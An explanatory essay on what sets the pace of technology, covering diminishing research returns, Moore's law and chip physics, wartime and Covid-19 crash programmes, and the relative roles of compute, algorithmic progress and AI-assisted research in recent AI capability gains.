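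Biology, too, is only part of the explanation. Scannell and colleagues also blamed more cautious regulators and inefficient research. A new drug also has to compete with successful older ones, many of which are now cheap. A decent blood pressure drug might have been a great success in 1960 but not worth launching in 2010. The long decline also seems to have stopped around 2010.

Alzheimer's disease is a clearer case, because the old drugs worked poorly and a good one would have made a great deal of money. Jeffrey Cummings and colleagues counted 244 compounds in trials for the disease between 2002 and 2012, of which only one won approval. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a company had an effective treatment and chose not to sell it.

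The 244 compounds weren't independent attempts, however, because many researchers shared the theory that clumps of a protein called amyloid cause the disease. Newer drugs that remove amyloid slow the decline only modestly. If the theory is mostly wrong, progress was slow partly because too many teams pursued it, and different funding decisions could have helped.

### Three kinds of limit

Some limits come from physical law, and no amount of spending can change them. A solar cell made from a single material can't turn more than about a third of ordinary sunlight into electricity. Lower-energy light passes through unused, and much of the energy in higher-energy light becomes heat. But this limit applies only to single-material cells. By stacking two materials, the Chinese manufacturer LONGi had reached almost 35% by 2025.

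A gap in knowledge can look like a physical limit until somebody fills it, as happened with the supposed 30-kelvin ceiling on superconductors. More researchers or a better choice of problems can lead to such discoveries sooner, but nobody can predict how much sooner.

Experiments also take time. If doctors want to know whether a treatment keeps patients alive for five years, they have to follow patients for five years. A company can pay for more trials at once, but it can't make those years pass faster. A different measurement can sometimes shorten the wait. Trials of HIV drugs became much quicker once researchers could measure the amount of virus in the blood instead of waiting for patients to fall ill.

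The Covid-19 vaccines show how much waiting can sometimes be removed. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine that December. Researchers already knew much about how to design it, and companies overlapped steps they would normally take in sequence. The virus was also spreading so fast that the main trial, with about 44,000 people, needed only a few months to record the 170 infections used in its final analysis. The same trial would have taken much longer with a rare disease.

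### What to look for

If many independent teams are trying to develop a technology and are stuck at about the same level, the obstacle is probably scientific rather than a company holding it back. This test works only if the teams are independent. BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had similar systems for cleaning diesel exhaust partly because they had agreed not to compete. Phone makers often buy their screens and camera sensors from the same few suppliers, so similar phones are weak evidence about what is possible. A university or a foreign government with no product to protect is a better comparison.

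Science also seems to be the obstacle when extra spending fails to produce results. In 1984 the US health secretary hoped that an HIV vaccine would be ready for testing in about two years. Governments, charities and companies then spent billions of dollars, and forty years later no vaccine had won approval. By contrast, the money for Covid-19 vaccines produced results within a year because researchers already had most of what they needed. A lack of results can also mean that people spent the money badly, so this evidence is strongest when funders have tried several approaches.

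Finally, leaks, court cases and archives may reveal a secret lead. The records of AT&T's answering machine did, as did an announcement in 1997 that Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had worked out a method of encryption in 1973. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently invented the same method in 1977, so GCHQ's lead lasted only about four years.

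Finding no hidden breakthrough is stronger evidence of a scientific limit for older technologies, because more of their records are public. The fusion programmes of the 1950s had strong reasons to hide a success, but their papers have been open for decades, so outsiders have been able to look for one. The records behind a phone released last year are still private, so nobody outside the company has been able to check whether it held back better technology.

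## How much can money and effort speed technology up?

Spending more on research usually speeds a technology up, but each extra dollar tends to buy less progress than the last. The best-known measurements come from Bloom and colleagues, who estimate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker. This measure therefore counts an expensive new laboratory as more effort, but not a rise in salaries alone.

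Computer chips are their most striking example. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find*, a magazine article that disputes their interpretation but not their figures, explains that research effort on chips grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing at the same 35% a year. If effort in 1971 counts as 1, productivity times effort gives:

*1971: 35 × 1 = 35% a year*

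*2014: 1.94 × 18 = 35% a year*

Research productivity therefore fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level, or by about 7% a year. Other fields show a similar pattern. Yields of major American crops grew about 1.5% a year from 1969 to 2009, while the research effort behind them grew 6- to 24-fold. For the whole American economy, NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* puts the fall in research productivity at 5.3% a year. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same speed.

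If the industry had never hired another researcher after 1971, chips would have been far less advanced by 2014, and many of the easier improvements would still have been available. These figures therefore don't mean that chips would have improved by only 2% a year in 2014 without the extra researchers.

### What doubling the effort buys

To estimate what extra effort buys, one needs an equation that separates the number of researchers from the difficulty of the remaining problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how AI might speed up research, uses this one:

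*g = α × S^λ × A^(−β)*

As before, *g* is the growth rate and *S* is research effort. *A* is the level the technology has reached, and *α* is now a constant. If *λ* is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number produces less than twice the progress. If *β* is above zero, progress gets harder as the technology advances. When effort grows at a steady rate, the technology's growth rate settles at *λ/β* times the growth rate of effort.

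Suppose a technology improves by 1.5% a year while research effort grows by 4% a year, and *λ* is 0.75. Then *β* must be 2. If governments and companies suddenly doubled their effort and then let it grow by 4% a year as before, the technology would at first improve by about 2.5% a year. After ten years it would be about 8% better than it would otherwise have been, or between five and six years ahead. In the very long run its growth rate would return to 1.5%, and it would be almost 18 years ahead, because that is how long effort would have taken to double anyway.

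More money and effort can therefore speed up progress, but only within limits. To keep the technology improving by 2.5% a year, people would have to increase their effort by almost 7% a year instead of 4%.

The size of the effect depends on *λ* and *β*, which are hard to tell apart in real data because effort and technology have usually grown together. Diminishing returns may also have a cause that has little to do with nature. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) presents a model in which progress speeds up less and less as a research community grows, because its members have to spend more of their time keeping up with each other's work. If so, better ways of sharing results might help as much as more money.

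### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

Bloom and colleagues concluded that ideas are getting harder to find, but economists have challenged this in several ways. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the work, questions the use of steady percentage growth as the benchmark. Intel's first processor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, so a 35% improvement added about 800. On a chip with two billion transistors, the same percentage adds 700 million. Even with 18 times as many researchers, each one accounts for almost 50,000 times as many added transistors. Percentages are still the better guide to what customers notice, since few people would notice 800 more transistors on a modern phone chip.

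*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth in output, which also depends on whether anyone uses the ideas. Fort and colleagues instead counted patents, using records from 1977 to 2021 of all American companies with employees. They found that the number of patents per dollar of research had risen. So had the number of breakthrough patents, meaning those whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones.

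They also estimated that a company that doubled its research budget in the late 1970s obtained about 20% more patents. By the 2010s, the figure was about 39%. These are correlations, and a company may raise its budget because it already has a promising idea. Both figures show diminishing returns, since the increase in patents was well below 100%.

Fort and colleagues and Bloom and colleagues could both be right, because they measure different things. If a field has 1,000 patents and adds 100 in a year, its stock grows by 10%. Once it has 10,000, adding 100 increases the stock by only 1%. Researchers who produce patents as fast as ever would then look a tenth as productive by a measure based on growth rates. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that an extra research dollar raises the growth rate of ideas. They also found a surge of breakthroughs during the personal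 computer and internet boom, followed by a decline. They think this fits a pattern in which research on one technology yields less as it matures, while new technologies create new opportunities.

The case for diminishing returns is therefore strongest for a single mature technology, such as the silicon chip. For the economy as a whole, some of the slowdown seems to happen after invention. In the data used by Fort and colleagues, the growth predicted from companies' patents stayed fairly steady throughout, but other factors reduced growth after about 2002. Asterisk suggests that the market has become worse at rewarding good ideas, because more productive companies no longer take as much business from less productive ones. Nobody has established why, but if powerful incumbents are the reason, companies are slowing economic growth without slowing invention.

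Evidence on the profitability of research agrees with the patent evidence but is harder to interpret. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) estimate that the return on an extra dollar of research by American manufacturers has doubled since the 1970s. They argue that if research were becoming so much less productive, managers would have noticed and spent less on it, but they have spent more. However, a company's return includes customers it takes from its rivals. For example, VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, appeared in 1979 and lost its lead to Lotus soon after 1983. Lotus's profits from replacing it overstate how much spreadsheets had improved. Ando and colleagues themselves conclude that innovations now become obsolete faster.

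### Moore's law as a timetable

Chips are also the best-known case of an industry appearing to choose its own pace. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for the next ten years. In 1975 he revised this to every two years. The prediction became known as Moore's law, and many have called it self-fulfilling, meaning it came true because the industry planned around it.

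Corporate planning around Moore's law can't explain its early years. Mollick (2006) interviewed Moore, who thought nobody had planned their business around his 1975 forecast. Mollick adds that the law looks more accurate than it was because people kept revising it as the industry changed. Moore also drew on inside knowledge of unreleased products. From the late 1970s the pace became much steadier, and the density of memory chips doubled about every 26 months until the mid-1990s. Mollick gives much of the credit to foreign competitors, who entered once manufacturing methods had become standard.

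A shared timetable can speed an industry up because no chipmaker can advance alone. A new generation of chips needs new machines, chemicals and materials from many suppliers, and a supplier that is ready two years before the others has nobody to sell to. Moore and his closest associates promoted Moore's law heavily because Intel depended on other companies to keep up, according to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of the law at Intel and at Fairchild, Moore's earlier company. Flamm (2004) writes in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* that chipmakers kept to the schedule because they expected their competitors to. He sees no reason in physics why the pace had to be the one Moore predicted.

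*International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) describes a 1991 workshop where nearly 100 people from American companies, universities and government planned how to bring chip technology forward by about one generation by 2000. People in the industry generally thought this was possible but questioned whether it would pay. So money was then holding chip technology back by perhaps three years. In 1992 about 200 experts drew up the first national roadmap, a 15-year list of what each part of the technology would have to achieve and when. When they updated it in 1994, they assumed that Moore's law would continue, partly because they couldn't agree on how much it would slow down.

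The industry soon overtook its roadmap. The 1992 version projected chips with features of 180 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in 2001 and 120 in 2004. Chipmakers reached 180 in 1999 and 130 in 2001, because they had begun to introduce a new generation every two years instead of every three. Each generation halved the area of a component, while the cost of a square centimetre of working silicon stayed about the same. Flamm calculates that the cost of a component would therefore fall by 21% a year with a new generation every three years, and by 29% with one every two. If clever design also kept shrinking chips as much as it had before, the annual falls would be 30% and 41%.

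Flamm thinks it may be impossible to say how much of the acceleration the roadmap caused. Korean and Taiwanese companies were also putting pressure on American ones at the time. In 1999 a new version of the roadmap called for a return to the three-year cycle, and the industry ignored it, which is evidence against the idea that chipmakers used the roadmap to agree on a comfortable pace.

Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* describes a different view, held by the chip executive Walden Rhines. He points out that the cost of an electronic switch was already falling along a learning curve in the days of vacuum tubes, long before Moore's law. This is a form of Wright's law, and it means chips would probably have become much cheaper even without a roadmap. The timing, though, would still have depended on how many switches the industry made.

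### Where physics pushed back

The industry could not plan its way around heat. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained in 1974 why packing more transistors onto a chip had not made it hotter. The power a transistor uses is roughly

*P = C × V² × f*

*C* reflects how much electric charge the transistor needs to switch, *V* is the voltage, and *f* is how many times it switches each second. If engineers make everything 30% smaller and lower the voltage by 30%, *C* also falls by 30% and the transistor can switch about 40% faster. It then uses half as much power and takes up half as much room. A square centimetre of chip gives off the same heat as before, even though it holds twice as many transistors and they run faster. Engineers call this *Dennard scaling*.

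Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s. Engineers couldn't lower the voltage much below one volt, because transistors would have leaked too much current when switched off. With the voltage fixed, the heat from each square centimetre would double in every generation. Intel's Pentium ran at 100 megahertz in 1994, and its successor reached 3,800 by late 2004. Ten years later, Intel's fastest mainstream desktop processor was rated at 4,000.

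Intel had planned to go further, but it cancelled a 4,000-megahertz Pentium in October 2004. Other chipmakers met the same problem at around the same time, which is good evidence that physics was responsible. The number of transistors kept rising, so Moore's law still held in its original form. Companies used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip, which helps only when a program can divide its work among them. Around 2010, new computers no longer felt much faster, but Intel was not holding back a faster design.

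Intel's later trouble with its 10-nanometre process, a name that by then didn't match any real measurement, had more to do with its own choices. The previous process reached the market in 2014, so on a two-year cycle the new one was due in 2016. In 2015 Intel postponed it to 2017, and it didn't sell the chips in large numbers until 2019. The company had tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area, instead of the usual factor of about two. The light it used couldn't draw such fine lines in one exposure, so it had to build up patterns from several, and too many chips came out faulty.

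The Taiwanese company TSMC began mass production of chips with a similar density in 2018, using the same kind of light, so Intel's choices probably caused at least the last year of its delay. The cause of the earlier part is less clear, because no other company was making such chips in 2016 or 2017. The delay affected phone buyers less than it affected Intel, since Apple was already selling phones with TSMC's chips in the autumn of 2018.

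Extreme ultraviolet light can print finer patterns on chips, but it took decades to become practical, even with heavy investment. Researchers began working on it in the 1980s, and the industry once hoped to use it by the mid-2000s. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC promised €1.38 billion for research at ASML, the Dutch company developing the machines, partly to speed up this work. Mass production began only in 2018 and 2019, largely because engineers had struggled to make the light source bright enough.

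### Crash programmes

Governments sometimes increase research spending many times over within months, which makes the effect of money easier to see. The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat studied one such increase in *America, Jump-Started* (2023). During the Second World War, the American Office of Scientific Research and Development and the committee that preceded it signed more than 2,200 research contracts with companies and universities, worth over half a billion dollars, or about $8 billion in 2020 dollars. That total excludes most of the spending on the atomic bomb, which the army took over.

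Radar progressed quickly because its most important new component already existed. In February 1940, John Randall and Harry Boot, two physicists in Birmingham, built a device that produced powerful short radio waves, which made small, precise radar sets possible. British scientists took one of the devices to the United States that September. A new laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had an experimental radar working on its roof by early 1941, and the laboratory employed almost 4,000 people by the end of the war.

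Money helped to raise penicillin production quickly in the 1940s, but it didn't quickly yield a practical way to synthesize the drug. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, and scientists in Oxford cured infected mice with it in 1940. The remaining problem was to grow enough of the mould that makes it. American companies learned to do this in large tanks, and output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 6.8 trillion in 1945. The government also paid chemists to look for a way to make penicillin without the mould. About a thousand worked on this in the United States and Britain, but nobody settled the structure of the molecule until 1945, and John Sheehan didn't find a practical method until 1957.

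Gross and Sampat found that the contracts also had lasting effects. Places that received more of them went on to produce more patents, a gap that opened during the war and continued until at least the 1970s. Their evidence is stronger on where and in which fields invention happened than on whether the whole country invented more, since some of the growth may have come at the expense of other places. Vannevar Bush, who ran the wartime agency, argued in 1945 that the country needed to pay for basic research because the war effort had drawn heavily on knowledge scientists had built up in peacetime.

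Covid-19 vaccines had a similarly long preparation. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter messenger RNA, the molecule that carries the vaccine's instructions into cells, so that it caused less inflammation. In 2017 other researchers described how to hold the spike protein of a related coronavirus in the shape that best trains the immune system. Moderna could therefore settle on a design within days of seeing the new virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and a volunteer received the first dose on March 16.

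Hussain Lalani and colleagues (2023), in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, estimate that the US government had spent $31.9 billion on these vaccines by March 2022. It spent only about $337 million of that before the pandemic, over some 35 years. Most of the rest paid for doses, some of which the government had committed to buy before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Pfizer took no US government money for development, but in July 2020 the government agreed to pay it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the vaccine succeeded.

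Promises like these encourage companies to overlap steps, as the vaccine makers did. Suppose a trial and a factory each take nine months. A cautious company waits for the trial result before it builds the factory, so customers wait 18 months. If the company starts both at once, they wait nine. If the factory costs $400 million and the vaccine has a one in four chance of failing, the expected waste is $100 million. A company might not risk that for an ordinary product, but in a pandemic, saving nine months is worth far more to the public.

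This works when people already know what they need to build and test, though even then it doesn't guarantee success. Merck, one of the world's most experienced vaccine makers, abandoned both of its Covid-19 vaccines in January 2021 after weak early results. That June, a messenger RNA vaccine from the German company CureVac proved less than 50% effective. Governments did well partly because they had backed several approaches. With HIV, where nobody knew which design would work, starting the factories early would have saved no time.

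### Prices steer research

Money can also affect research without anyone running a programme. In 1932 the economist John Hicks suggested that when something becomes expensive, people try to invent ways of using less of it, an idea economists call *induced innovation*. David Popp tested it in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002), using American patents from 1970 to 1994, a period that included two large jumps in the price of oil. He followed 11 technologies that supply or save energy, such as solar cells and heat pumps.

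Popp estimated that a 10% rise in energy prices eventually increases these technologies' share of all patents by about 3.5%, and that more than half of the effect comes within five years. If prices doubled, the share would rise by about 28%. Because he measured a share, the result shows that prices change what researchers work on, but not that they make researchers invent more overall. Some of the extra work on heat pumps may have come from engineers who would otherwise have improved something else.

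Popp also found more invention in fields where inventors had more useful earlier work to build on. He used citations to judge how useful each field's earlier patents had been to later inventors. High oil prices increased invention less in fields with little useful work to build on.

Governments can steer research in the same way. Nick Johnstone, Ivan Haščič and Popp (2010), in *Renewable Energy Policies and Technological Innovation*, studied patents in 25 countries from 1978 to 2003. General support for renewable energy mostly encouraged inventors to work on technologies that were already close to competing with fossil fuels, such as wind power. Solar power was still so expensive that it needed its own subsidies. A government that had relied on a general policy might have concluded that solar technology could not progress, when inventors had better prospects in other technologies.

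## What sets the pace of AI capability: compute, ideas or spending decisions?

AI companies have rapidly raised their research spending, but its effect is hard to isolate because they also built much larger computers, found better methods and added a new stage of training within the same few years.

Using more training compute usually makes a model better. So does *algorithmic progress*, meaning better methods that let a model reach the same ability with less compute. The term usually includes better training data. Developers can also improve a model after pretraining, mainly through reinforcement learning, which uses additional compute and whose methods are also improving.

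Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they estimate how much of the improvement in AI capability extra compute would explain and attribute the rest to better methods. Most estimates therefore count gains from reinforcement learning as algorithmic progress, along with anything else the researchers overlooked.

### One scale for many tests

Any such estimate needs a measure of ability that works over several years, and a single *benchmark*, or standard test, rarely does. Two early models may both score zero on a hard mathematics test even though one is far better, and two recent ones may both get full marks on an easy test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that

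*score = σ(α × (C − D))*

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function *σ* is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. If a benchmark had a difficulty of 2 and an *α* of 3, GPT-4 would score about 23% and GPT-5 about 88%.

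A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores together. Two models can then be compared on one scale even if they were never given the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests. Epoch AI, the research organisation where three of the authors work, publishes an updated version in different units as the *Epoch Capabilities Index*.

A single number can't show how a model's abilities vary between tasks. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than the scale predicted and worse on one that used pictures, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Companies also train their models for the kinds of tasks in benchmarks, so scores may improve faster than usefulness.

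The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The top ten models, from several companies, were within about 0.2 units of each other, or four to five months of progress. A shared limit would be expected to keep them this close, but the companies are hardly independent, since they buy similar chips and read much of the same research.

### Six times less compute a year

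Ho and colleagues then separated compute from methods with a second equation:

*C = k × ln(F) + b*

*F* is training compute, *k* is how much capability extra compute adds, and *b* is the quality of the methods. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in one family share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

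*e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6*

If a model took 60 days to train, then a year later better methods would let the same computers train an equally good one in about ten days. Those methods account for 0.3 of the 0.55 units of capability gained each year, or slightly more than half. The remaining 0.25 implies that training compute grew a little over fourfold a year.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain, with a range from no saving to fiftyfold. Most of the uncertainty comes from *k*, which is estimated from only four models in each family. The Llama 2 family gives a fourfold saving each year, and the Llama 3.1 family gives a twentyfold saving. Compute seemed to add less capability in the Llama 3.1 models, so better methods must account for more of the overall improvement. Ho and colleagues don't know why that family is different, and they trust its estimate less.

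*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, an institute concerned with the dangers of AI, gives a much higher figure. It estimates that the compute later developers needed to match an already achieved level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year from 2023 to 2025. The estimate comes from a line drawn through models that each used less compute than any earlier one to reach a given level.

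A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objects that the result depends mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used very large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Suppose the best methods improve sixfold a year, but the first model to reach some level used five times the compute it needed. A year later, an efficient developer could match it with a thirtieth of the compute. The catch-up figure is useful for judging how soon a smaller company might match today's best model, but it probably overstates how fast the best methods improve.

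Both estimates also assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every size, but some evidence contradicts this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay that draws on work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, describes two large improvements. The first was the switch in 2017 and 2018 to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the previous design grows as models get bigger. The second, in 2022, corrected a rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text. The error in the rule may have lasted for years partly because it made little difference until companies were training very large models.

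If some ideas produce large gains only at large scale, the contributions of compute and ideas can't be fully separated. A company with little compute might test the transformer, see a modest gain and move on, while a company with much more would find the same idea very valuable and would have had a reason to look for it.

Anthropic's Kaplan reported on December 4, 2026, that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and some with far fewer. Outsiders estimate that GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵. If a model released three and a half years later used five times as much, or about 10²⁶, the extra compute would add about 0.27 units and better methods 1.04, based on Ho and colleagues' central figures. Methods would therefore account for roughly four-fifths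 of the gain.

Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high. If the error is larger for recent models than for older ones, Ho and colleagues' method underestimates algorithmic progress, because it would attribute some gains to compute that was never used. Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource for AI research. That is compatible with his other claim, since researchers need compute to find out which ideas work.

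### The acceleration of 2024

AI progress sped up in the spring of 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes this as a 90% acceleration, and reports that growth in the length of tasks models can complete sped up by 40% in October 2024.

The method for detecting such changes isn't very reliable by itself. When Ho and colleagues tried it on artificial data with no acceleration, it produced a false alarm 38% of the time on average. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, three of four measures sped up, which makes a false alarm less likely, though the measures may share some of the same flaws. The exception was a set of programming puzzles that allows five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

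The most likely cause is the arrival of *reasoning models*, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, shows how much this later training can add. The capability scores use Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
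|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3 predict text about equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four but scored well below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, also had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

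Reasoning models depended on a good idea, but they also changed where companies could best spend their money. While OpenAI was getting disappointing results from GPT-4.5, reinforcement learning offered more capability for less money than further pretraining. That gave companies a commercial reason to postpone spending on pretraining.

### Why did OpenAI's loss suddenly fall faster?

OpenAI's pretraining record is consistent with that choice. The company published the loss of 13 models on programs from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), writing for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

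These small numbers correspond to real differences in prediction. If loss is measured with natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 means that it typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 40%. A loss of 0.76 means about 47%. That improvement would take almost seven years at the old rate and less than one at the new rate. OpenAI says its models began producing groundbreaking mathematics once the company upgraded to one with a loss of about 0.76.

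A delay in pretraining could explain the break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar losses. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then the company would also have had far more computers than it was using for pretraining, so it could enlarge its models several times in quick succession.

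OpenAI similarly attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

If the loss is falling faster because of catching up, it should soon start falling more slowly again, since catching up can happen only once. If it is falling faster because AI is doing more of the research, the fast rate could continue or increase. A few models released within months of each other are too little evidence to tell which explanation is right, and models trained in 2027 would be much better evidence.

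The break could also be partly a measurement error. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures ignore a change in how OpenAI's models split text into pieces, which affects the score. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test used little text. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration. Better training on code would also improve these scores more than it would improve the model's general ability.

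METR was also puzzled that the capability indices show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation that METR published on December 5. Models differ in how much they benefit from writing more text as they work on a problem. Loss depends only on how well the pretrained model predicts, whereas a benchmark score also depends on how much the finished model gains from writing more. If a new model predicts much better but gains less from writing more than its predecessors, its loss could drop sharply while its score stays on trend. METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviewed the note less than its usual reports.

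### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR had already looked for automation's effect at Anthropic, spending eleven weeks examining internal data in the late summer and autumn of 2026. Anthropic gave METR's researchers test scores for unreleased models, records of computer use and access to staff for about 15 interviews.

METR's report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index had been growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that staff's use of AI probably explained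 most of the acceleration. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) attributes about 80% of the acceleration to staff's use of AI.

Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using its best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but even a twelvefold increase could be consistent with development going only twice as fast. Suppose an improvement takes 100 days, including 45 spent waiting for experiments to run. If staff do the other 55 days' work 12 times as fast, the whole job takes just under 50 days.

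Using a different method, METR researcher Thomas Kwa calculated that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output (Kwa, 2026). He based this on the code written at Anthropic, where staff were adding eight times as much a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. He assumed that the new code was as good as the old and no more verbose, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

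The public can't properly check METR's reasoning. METR wrote about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could publish its conclusions and disclose when they relied on removed material. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, writing that the material was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. If he is right, Anthropic's secrecy is slowing its rivals down.

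The acceleration may also have a less dramatic cause, reinforcement learning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, observes that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, by about a factor of two. OpenAI sped up in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents weren't good enough then. Anthropic may simply have gotten the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year or so later.

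A single unusually strong model could also account for some of the acceleration. The scores of Anthropic's public models, taken alone, fit a one-off jump with Claude Mythos fairly well. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, spring 2026) notes that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, so it might have been about five times as large. METR's finding about compute counts against this explanation, and the unreleased models from later in the year also did better than a one-off jump would predict. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits the scores quite well.

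So Anthropic probably sped up, but it is much less certain how much of the speedup AI caused. METR thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Its estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, which are easier to test than ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models doing far worse on messy real projects than benchmarks suggest. If so, the rate at which models improve on tests could double without their usefulness to researchers growing twice as fast.

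### Chips, power and time

Companies decide how much to spend on AI, but the supply of chips and electricity limits what they can buy and run. In 2025 the shortage affected what OpenAI trained. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated for Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that the company had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of that year. If GPT-5 had followed the pattern of earlier versions, pretraining it would have taken 10²⁷ operations and occupied at least 200,000 chips, and perhaps half of OpenAI's supply, for about three months. OpenAI needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments, and it used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

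Spending more relieves the shortage slowly. To make a version 100 times larger than the last every two years, a company would have to increase its computing capacity tenfold each year, which You considers unrealistic. Making one every three years would require almost a fivefold increase each year, which he thinks might be feasible.

Getting enough electricity adds to the wait. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of that period, can draw about 700 watts, or around 1,400 with cooling and other equipment. A data centre with 800,000 of them would need about 1.1 gigawatts, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Connecting a site of that size to the grid can take years. A company can pay to avoid some of the delay, as Elon Musk's xAI did in 2024 by installing gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis.

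A company chooses how many of its chips to use for paying customers. Transformer cites one estimate that serving customers took 44% of OpenAI's compute. If a company cut that share to 34% and used the rest for training, its training compute would rise from 56% to 66% of the total. By Ho and colleagues' central estimate of *k*, its next model would gain about 0.03 units, which is less than three weeks of progress at the usual rate. Doubling its training compute would put it only about two and a half months ahead.

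These figures leave out the experiments that extra chips would allow, which might matter more in the long run. They also leave out sales. A company that served fewer customers would earn less and might have less to spend on chips the following year, so favouring research too heavily could eventually slow it down.

Some parts of developing a model are hard to speed up, however much a company spends. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three or four months, and each step in a run depends on the one before. Researchers can test ideas on smaller models first, but an idea whose benefit grows with model size may show little benefit in those tests.

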